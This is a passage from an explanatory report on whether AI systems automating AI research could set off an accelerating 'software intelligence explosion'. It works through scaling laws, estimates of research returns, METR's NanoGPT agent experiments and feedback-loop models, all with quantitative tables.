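| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The total amounts to 11.7 doublings of efficiency, and the two scale-dependent changes supply 88 percent of them. It works out at 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 operations the same inventions are worth only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is less than hardware gained over the period. (An earlier version of the paper had somewhat higher rates, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites them as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.)

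The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the design gives a constant twofold saving over them. The design never changes during the series, so the apparent progress comes entirely from using it at larger scales.

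### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics processors. The conclusions about 2023 models extend the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the slopes matter a lot. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 operations. Gundlach and colleagues also note that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They did no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning.

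*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the study shows "conclusively" that it is wrong to treat software as a multiplier that works equally well at every scale. That seems fair for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain, and so is whether it holds for all the improvements developers have found since.

Some evidence suggests that the study understates how much software progress depends on scale. It counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Reinforcement learning probably needs a certain scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward success.

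Other evidence suggests that some software progress did not depend on growing compute. Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily. gpt-oss-20b was also trained with roughly as much compute as GPT-3. It may have benefited from the output of larger models, but the comparison at least shows that a developer can now get much more from a training run of that size.

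### What happens if training compute stops growing?

In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so the largest training runs can't keep growing as they have. If past gains came mostly from applying a few inventions at larger scales, that source of progress would end. Forethought used the earlier version of Gundlach's results to compare efficiency gains with and without growing compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

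The extreme model that the previous section took from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with A for algorithm quality and T for training compute, can be written as

capability = min(A, T) × T

The table follows an imaginary company that discovers an excellent algorithm in year 0, long before it has the compute to make full use of it. Its compute grows fourfold a year for the next two years, then stays constant.

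| Year | Training compute (T) | Algorithm quality (A) | Capability | Measured efficiency (capability / T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 2,560,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 2,560,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,000,000 | 2,560,000 | 1,600 |

Up to year 2, an outsider who divides capability by compute will conclude that software is improving fourfold a year, though the algorithm hasn't changed. When compute stops growing, the apparent software progress stops too. In year 4 automated researchers make the algorithms 100 times better, but capability doesn't rise, because it can't exceed T², or 2,560,000, until the company gets more chips.

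If the company instead starts with poor algorithms, say A at 100 and T at 1,600, better software alone can raise capability 16-fold before it reaches the same ceiling. So even this model allows a burst of progress on fixed compute, and its size depends on how far the algorithms lag behind the hardware. The historical estimates can't show how large that lag is today.

The fitted scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers also differ from the model in that they have no point at which a better algorithm stops helping. If a company in 2012 had already had enough compute for training runs of 10^22 operations and had never bought more, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would still have immediately made its training several hundred times as efficient. It would have missed the further gain from running the same Transformer at 10^23 or 10^24 operations, so any later progress would have depended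 on new discoveries. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that large ones are rare. Apart from the switch to the Transformer, the improvements they count add up to less than a tenfold gain by 2023.

Forethought suggests a less pessimistic reading of the same evidence. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the methods available at today's scale may be unlike those available at 10^18 operations, and there may be more of them. Past progress would then be a poor guide to whether future progress will be faster or slower. There might also be more left to discover if an intelligence explosion began after a much larger build-up of compute than if it began now.

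Scale dependence also affects estimates of the returns to research effort, the subject of the next section, because these usually attribute to researchers some gains that may have come from larger training runs. Mainly for this reason, Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, though he didn't rule it out.

### Would researchers find other methods on a fixed budget?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that past improvements may favor large runs because compute kept growing, and that a fixed budget might lead researchers to other methods. While compute was growing severalfold a year, a method that helped in large runs was worth more than one that helped only in small runs. A method that needed far more compute than anyone had was worth very little, and nobody could have tested it. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the kind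 of technology people develop depends on which inputs are scarce.

Ho suspected that methods which greatly improve runs of a fixed size are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. The argument from incentives weakens that inference for the leading companies, which had little need for such methods, but less so for universities and small companies. These have been short of compute for years and would have gained a great deal from methods that suit small runs. Yet the public recipes that Patel and Han tested improved by only 1.24-fold a year at 10^19 operations, or 1.57-fold with better data.

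The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 is better evidence for the argument. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs didn't contribute to the fall, and the target stayed the same. It isn't clear why this figure is so much higher than the 15-fold gain Patel and Han measured. Part of the reason may be that training time also falls when code makes better use of the same chips, which doesn't show up in a count of operations. Tuning a method to one target can also produce savings that don't carry over to other models.

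In 2026, METR tested AI agents on a related task, speeding up the training of a small model called NanoGPT. People can still find savings on this small, fixed task, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the cost of human contributors' labor at about $2,500 for each further 1 percent of speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly leveled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

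Patel and Han propose repeating the comparison of yearly recipes and datasets at several much larger scales. This would show how much past improvements depend on scale, and it would replace Gundlach's long extrapolation with measurements. It couldn't show why, because under both explanations, methods developed while compute was growing would work best in large runs.

Telling the explanations apart would require changing what researchers are looking for. Ho suggests studying software progress when researchers are short of compute. One way would be to give several teams, of people or AI agents, the same total compute for experiments. Some would have to improve training runs of a fixed size, while the others would work toward runs that grow every few months. Without equal totals, the effect of run size would be confused with the effect of how many ideas each team can test, which is a separate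 possible bottleneck. If the teams with fixed runs kept finding savings at a steady rate, that would suggest past progress depended on scale because of what researchers were aiming for. If their progress faded while the other teams' continued, the methods themselves would seem to work better in large runs, and a fixed stock of chips would limit software progress much more tightly.

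## Do the returns to AI research allow progress to accelerate?

Software efficiency has improved severalfold a year, but the research effort behind it has also grown quickly. AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress only if they added effort faster than recalcitrance rose.

Economists have a standard model of the returns to research. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies, and others have since applied it to chips, crops and software.

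### The growth model

The model says that

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

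growth rate of A = δ × E^λ / A^β

This model is Bostrom's equation with units, with effort in the numerator and recalcitrance, which rises as A^β, in the denominator. Progress here means proportional gains in efficiency, so it accelerates when each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

With a fixed research staff, progress slows whenever β is above zero. Steady growth requires growing effort, and in the long run the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

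growth rate of A / growth rate of E = λ/β = r

This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate it. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research inputs. From 1948 to 2014, for example, US productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year and research inputs by 5.2 percent, so r was about 0.27.

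Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Writing E as kA, with k a constant, gives

growth rate of A = δ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

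| β | r | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, yet progress accelerates in the top one. The model must eventually fail in that row, because the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months. In reality, r has to fall below 1 at some point as software approaches its physical limits.

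The assumption that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, A, is less secure than the algebra. If A measures how efficiently a company can run a given model, doubling A allows twice as many copies on the same hardware. But most estimates of A measure training efficiency, where a gain produces a more capable model instead of more copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion to A, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

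### What do past data say about r?

For US productivity, Erdil and colleagues fitted the full model and got an r of about 0.25, close to the simple ratio. However, researchers and productivity both grew so steadily that the 67 years of data carried about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They couldn't statistically reject a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference to productivity.

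Computer chess is the best measured of the software fields the team studied. The open-source chess program Stockfish has a long record of improvements, which the team converted into equivalent savings of compute. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Stockfish's shared testing platform. This gave an r of 0.825, which is below the threshold, though the input counts experiments rather than people.

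For other kinds of software, the team had much less data and got much wider ranges. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates for three areas of AI in 2025, which Chan and colleagues report. The table compares the two sets of 90 percent intervals. (SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best solution under simple numerical constraints.)

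| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | – | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | – |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three intervals reach well below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. They relied heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so their conclusion adds little independent evidence.

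Research seems to have much higher returns in software than in the economy as a whole, but the data are compatible with both rapid acceleration and progress that fades out.

### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and the growth rate after full automation is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last.

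The calculation starts with a doubling of efficiency in 4.5 months, about the pace that the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimated for recent years. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Efficiency would have risen about 360-fold by then, compared with 14-fold if the doubling time had stayed at 4.5 months.

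The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace even though a company that had just automated its research would probably have many more researchers than before. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least a few million researchers.

The 17-month estimate is fragile in other respects. It grows in proportion to the length of the first doubling, so starting from the eight-month doubling time in the 2024 study of language models would give about 30 months. The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas research on other fields usually finds that adding researchers makes each one less productive. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months and require nearly a million-fold gain in efficiency.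 With λ back at 1.40 but r at 0.73, the bottom of the interval for computer vision, the fifth doubling would take 19 months instead of 1.5.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) took this uncertainty into account by running many simulations with different values. The scenario begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The simulations gave these rough probabilities:

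| Progress, at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20 percent | 10 percent |

Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

Much of this comes from the initial jump in research effort rather than later acceleration. Forethought assumes that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median speedup, a company would make four years' worth of overall progress in a year even if r were exactly 1. Someone could therefore accept the 60 percent figure and still doubt that self-improvement would keep speeding up.

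How long any acceleration lasts depends on how much room for improvement remains. Forethought puts the limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software of the first fully automated company, based partly on a comparison with how efficiently people learn. It assumes r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2, progress begins to slow after a sixth of the distance. That is a little under a hundredfold gain in training efficiency if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. Forethought calls the distance a massive uncertainty and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

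### Are the estimates too high or too low?

The median of 1.2 is the result of several large adjustments to one estimate for computer vision:

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
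| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, and most of them are guesses. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, the final figure would be about 0.6. Forethought settled on a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

Forethought's r also differs from λ/β because it includes a factor, α, for how much research depends on thinking rather than on compute for experiments. Forethought sets α at 0.5, so an r of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4. If the same factor applied to the average that Chan and colleagues used, it would lower their r from 1.4 to 0.7. Whether the returns to AI research allow progress to accelerate could therefore depend on α alone.

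The adjustment for hardware, which allows for gains that depended on larger training runs, has the most direct evidence behind it. OpenAI estimated that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI estimated 9 months. OpenAI's estimate leaves out some of these gains because it tracks the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. Correcting the average of 1.4 in the same proportion gives about 0.8, which would turn the 17-month acceleration into a slowdown.

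*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a newer calculation that counts both people and compute as research effort. It estimates that efficiency and effort each grew about threefold a year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold, though in that paper r is only one of three factors that determine whether progress accelerates. The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would give an r of 2.1, and the 2.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues traced to known inventions would give 0.7. Whitfill's rough correction for selection bias, if right, would put r close to 0.1.

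Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. But ideas cross between fields, and a count that leaves out a neighboring field gives the wrong r unless the number of researchers in that field grew at the same rate as the number counted. The count also misses industry researchers who publish nothing, and they may do much of the work on leading models.

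Estimates of r may also be too low. Most leave out the fast progress made after pretraining, including in reinforcement learning and better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace a single genius. If so, gains in capability would add more to research effort than the model allows.

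None of the data come from conditions like those of an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested the model mainly where inputs and outputs grew by a few percent a year, whereas full automation could multiply research effort many times over within months. The model also sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel. It implies that an infinite number of researchers would finish everything at once, but in practice some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

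### A direct test on a small training problem

A more direct approach is to give AI agents a research problem and compare their returns with those of people. METR (2026) did this in its NanoGPT test. The task comes from the NanoGPT "speedrun", a public contest to train the model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 over 82 records.

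METR first estimated how much human labor the progress took. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster, had taken them about 142 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled those estimates up because they were lower than contributors' own reports. Both methods pointed to roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, which at $150 an hour gives the $2,500 mentioned earlier. The figure leaves out most background reading and discussion, so the true cost may be higher.

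A further 1 percent gain in efficiency cost about the same when training took 1.5 minutes as when it took 3 minutes. Efficiency had doubled without any visible rise in recalcitrance, which corresponds to a β of about zero. Taken literally, this would make r enormous, but METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range. Early in the contest, a 1 percent gain cost only about $200 because contestants mostly used techniques that others had already developed. Once those ran out, contestants had to invent their own, and the cost rose more than tenfold.

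METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026. Each had up to 32 graphics processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR summarized the results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero. Their apparent gains were noise and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which is roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

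The three newest models kept improving after the first few thousand dollars, but more and more slowly, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same amount of speed. Human returns stayed roughly constant over the range METR studied, so people overtook the models on larger budgets.

The horizons are rough estimates that depend on how much human labor costs for a 1 percent speedup. If it costs $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon drops to $120. METR's setup was also inefficient, with 70 to 90 percent of most budgets going to experiments. Cheaper experiments would help, but METR didn't expect them to raise the maximum speedup.

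The kind of improvement matters too. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept. He liked some of the changes, especially GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the processors. But he described most of them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few settings.

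### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare research to picking apples with the help of a robot that works cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. It quickly clears the apples within reach, and then someone taller has to do the rest. Let h be the share of apples that the robot can reach, H and R the spending on humans and robots, and p and q the rates at which each finds apples. Then

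apples remaining = h × e^(−pH − qR) + (1 − h) × e^(−pH)

Humans and the robot can both pick the low apples in the first term, but only humans can pick the high ones in the second. Suppose the robot can reach 40 percent of the apples and finds them five times as fast as a human for the same money. The table shows how many apples remain if the robot or a human picks alone.

| Spending (in units where p = 1 and q = 5) | Left by the robot | Left by the human |
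|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75 percent | 82 percent |
| 0.4 | 65 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 60 percent | 37 percent |
| 2 | 60 percent | 14 percent |

The robot achieves more than the human on small budgets, but spending more than 1 unit on it achieves almost nothing. A second robot of the same height doesn't help either. The best plan is to use the robot until its returns fall to the human's level and then pay people. A new AI model therefore brings a one-time jump in progress, after which human research continues at its old proportional rate.

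The growth model describes the state of the software with one number, A, and treats more AI labor as more research of every kind. The apple-picking model tracks which improvements are left. Doubling the number of agents doubles useful effort only while there are improvements they can find. After that, E stops growing in proportion to A, and an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

Records from the speedrun support the distinction. Muon, a training method that people developed during the contest, cut training time by 21 percent and has since been used to train models with a trillion parameters. Two early improvements from AI systems saved about 1 percent each, one by replacing slow code with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations. Agents can still find many small gains. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days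 in March 2026, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones, for a combined improvement of about 11 percent.

The NanoGPT results are better evidence about how far automation had come by mid-2026 than about what would happen once it is complete. The estimates of r assume AI systems that can do everything human researchers do, and the agents in METR's test clearly couldn't. Stronger models have appeared since, but Chan and colleagues note that even GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers finish in hours or days.

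Being able to find only some improvements also doesn't rule out self-improvement. If the improvements an agent finds make its successor more capable, the successor can find improvements that the agent couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty measure capability by the length of task that an agent can complete. Progress is self-reinforcing if each doubling of that length leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. This depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain at each level of capability, which nobody has measured. The number probably varies between kinds of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to run out sooner in pretraining than in work such as improving prompts, because testing a pretraining idea at full scale is slow and expensive.

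If agents become good enough, their returns will stop falling below those of people, and the expenditure horizon will no longer exist. METR suggests then measuring agents the same way as people, by the cost of each further 1 percent. Those measurements would show how quickly research gets harder for AI systems, which researchers estimating r currently have to infer from human research.

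## Where do scaling laws still enter the software feedback loop?

The returns to research effort, r, describe how much software improves when more research goes into it. For progress to feed on itself, better software must also lead to more research. In the growth model, this step was an assumption that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. In practice, the step usually has two parts: a more efficient training method produces a more capable model, which then does more or better research. A scaling law still matters for the first part because it relates what goes into training a model to how capable the model becomes.

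### A condition with three factors

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* splits the loop into parts that researchers could measure separately. Each part is an elasticity or a ratio of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it speeds up without any growth in chips or human staff, when

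r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The factors multiply because a gain in A passes through each response in turn. If the response of capability to efficiency is 2, a 1 percent gain in A raises capability by 2 percent. If the response of research effort to capability is 0.4, effort then rises by 0.8 percent. In the growth model, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so it changes by 0.8λ − β percent, which is positive only if r, or λ/β, is above 1.25. When effort rises in exact proportion to A, the two responses multiply to 1, which is why only r mattered in the previous section.

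The scaling law comes in through the response of capability to efficiency. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, the product of A and training compute. Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling training compute, so this factor equals the slope that scaling studies measure. If the slope were half as steep, one of the other two factors would have to be twice as large to keep the loop going. (The equality breaks down to the extent that better methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.)

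### How strong is the loop?

The paper takes r to be 1, since efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the slope. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. These models differ in their methods as well as their compute, so the slope is less reliable than one from a controlled series of training runs.

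With those two values, the condition requires research effort to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for each additional ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured the real figure, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a generous estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a survey in which its engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over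 16 points compounds from about 9 percent per point. The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The 16 points are also approximate, because the survey comes from Mythos Preview's system card while the score is for Opus 4.8.

The table gives the increase in research effort that the condition requires for each doubling of efficiency, at three values of r. The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

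| | Per ECI point | Per doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Required if r is 1 | 15 percent | 100 percent |
| Required if r is 1.2 | 13 percent | 78 percent |
| Required if r is 1.9 | 8 percent | 44 percent |
| Implied by a fourfold gain over 16 points | 9 percent | 48 percent |

(The figures per point are continuous growth rates, so 15 percent a point compounds to about 100 percent over 4.5 points.)

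If r is 1, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. If r is 1.9, it is just above the threshold. However, Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers as the input. Compute for experiments was growing quickly in the same years and probably produced some of the progress they attribute to researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, that growth would stop, so 1.9 is likely too high for this purpose.

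Counting compute as a research input also lowers the gain in total research effort, because the engineers' fourfold gain applies to their own work and not to the chips. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their spending efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity. A fourfold gain in labor would then raise total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 2.9 percent per point. On that accounting, the loop has less than a fifth of the strength it needs.

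But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If engineers gained nothing over the first 8 points and the entire fourfold increase came over the last 8, the recent return would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold even if r is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the return is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

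r may also be changing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, r is now below 1 unless efficiency growth has sped up to match. The paper leaves the increase in agent compute out of its calculation on the grounds that coding agents probably still account for a small part of research spending.

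### Why the choice of capability scale doesn't matter

The ECI is one of many possible capability scales, and the required rise in research effort per point would not be 15 percent on another, but the underlying condition would be the same. On the 2020 scaling curve, a 1 percent increase in effective compute raises accuracy in Ord's sense, the inverse of the loss, by only 0.05 percent. If r is 1, research effort would then have to rise by 20 percent for each 1 percent gain in accuracy. This requirement and the 15 percent per ECI point both mean that effort must double when efficiency doubles. On a scale where capability appears to improve more slowly, each unit of capability is also worth more research, and the two effects cancel.

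Arguments about diminishing returns often depend on the scale used to measure performance. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess ratings. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, with strength defined so that the ratio between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so they have improved exponentially in strength. Thorstad's evidence that exponential growth in computing brings only linear growth in performance is open to the objection that it also depends on the choice of scale.

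The scale still affects how people would describe the result. Ord points out that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm doesn't. Efficiency could also accelerate without capability doing so, for example if models were close to some ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports no sign of this in past data, since the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

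A bigger problem is that the ECI covers many abilities, while the loop needs only those that help find better algorithms. Those could improve faster than the index, because optimizing an algorithm has clear goals and quick feedback. The paper therefore considers a "narrow" acceleration, in which algorithms improve faster and faster but most economically useful abilities don't. A return measured per ECI point could miss the start of this acceleration.

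### Is the loop 5 to 10 times too weak?

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and concluded that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, whereas the paper's own figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Less generous assumptions about productivity easily produce a shortfall as large as Naam's. Counting labor as a third of research effort makes the loop 5.3 times too weak. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which over the same 16 points would make the loop 3.6 to 7.3 times too weak. Applying both corrections would make it 11 to 22 times too weak. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable estimate of the average return so far, but a much weaker guide to the return on the next few points,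 which determines whether progress is about to accelerate.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) summarizes Naam's other arguments. AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress should take exponentially more compute and money. Progress also shows no sign yet of accelerating. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress takes more research spending than the last.

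The rising effort needed for each efficiency gain is evidence about recalcitrance, but r already includes it. If r is 1, ideas are getting harder to find at a rate that requires effort to double for each doubling of efficiency. Anyone who uses a measured r and then treats this rising effort as a further reason to expect a slowdown is counting it twice.

A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference as long as a company keeps adding staff and chips. In the growth model, a loop with strength x multiplies the long-run rate of software progress by 1/(1 − x). At a strength of 0.56, the value implied by the fourfold survey figure, software would improve 2.3 times as fast as it would with no feedback. At strengths of 0.1 to 0.2, Naam's range, it would improve 11 to 25 percent faster. Evidence that AI is speeding up research therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop could run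 without growing inputs. Smith cites METR's assessment of Anthropic as a counterargument to Naam, but the assessment could be right about a speedup while Naam is right about the threshold.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies more directly in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His main evidence is models' progress in mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the fall of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at, because it rewards persistence and connections between fields, and because experiments can check the answers. If he is right, the response of research effort to capability will depart from its recent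 average. It could be small for years and then jump once models can do the parts of research that are now bottlenecks.

Naam accepts that he might be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

### When would diminishing returns to compute decide the matter?

A scaling law could settle the argument by itself only if research effort depended on capability in a particular way. The table compares two companies in the accelerating case of the growth model, where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, which makes r equal to 2. Both start with 10 units of research effort, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. At one company, effort is proportional to A, so it doubles each time efficiency doubles. At the other, effort is proportional to the logarithm of A, so each doubling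 of efficiency adds 1 unit.

| Research effort | Effort at the start of each doubling | Length of each doubling, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to A | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| Proportional to log A | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12, 15.5, 20, 26, 35 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both companies. Progress slows at the second because its research effort hardly grows.

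The argument from a scaling law to rising recalcitrance depends on roughly this assumption. The ECI rises by about 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute. If each point added the same absolute amount of research, effort would grow with log A, and no fixed value of r could keep progress accelerating. In the example, r would have to be above 6.9 at the start and above 13.9 ten doublings later.

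If each ECI point instead raises research effort by the same percentage, this exponential relationship cancels the logarithm in the scaling law, and effort grows as a power of A. At 9 percent per point, the exponent is 0.56, so progress accelerates if r is above about 1.8. Diminishing returns to compute are equally steep in both cases, but the cases differ in how much research effort a fixed gain in capability adds.

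The available evidence consists of about two observations, a gain near zero in early 2025 and a gain of at most fourfold in 2026, and a straight line fits them as well as an exponential curve. On a straight line, each point adds about 0.19 times the original productivity. That is a 19 percent increase at the beginning but only about 5 percent by the end, and the percentage would keep shrinking. Surveying the same researchers about each new model could show fairly quickly which curve fits better, especially if the surveys measured output as well as opinions.

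### Cheaper inference

Software can also increase research effort without producing a more capable model. Halving the compute needed to run an existing model doubles the number of automated researchers the same chips can run. This gain does not depend on the training-compute scaling law.

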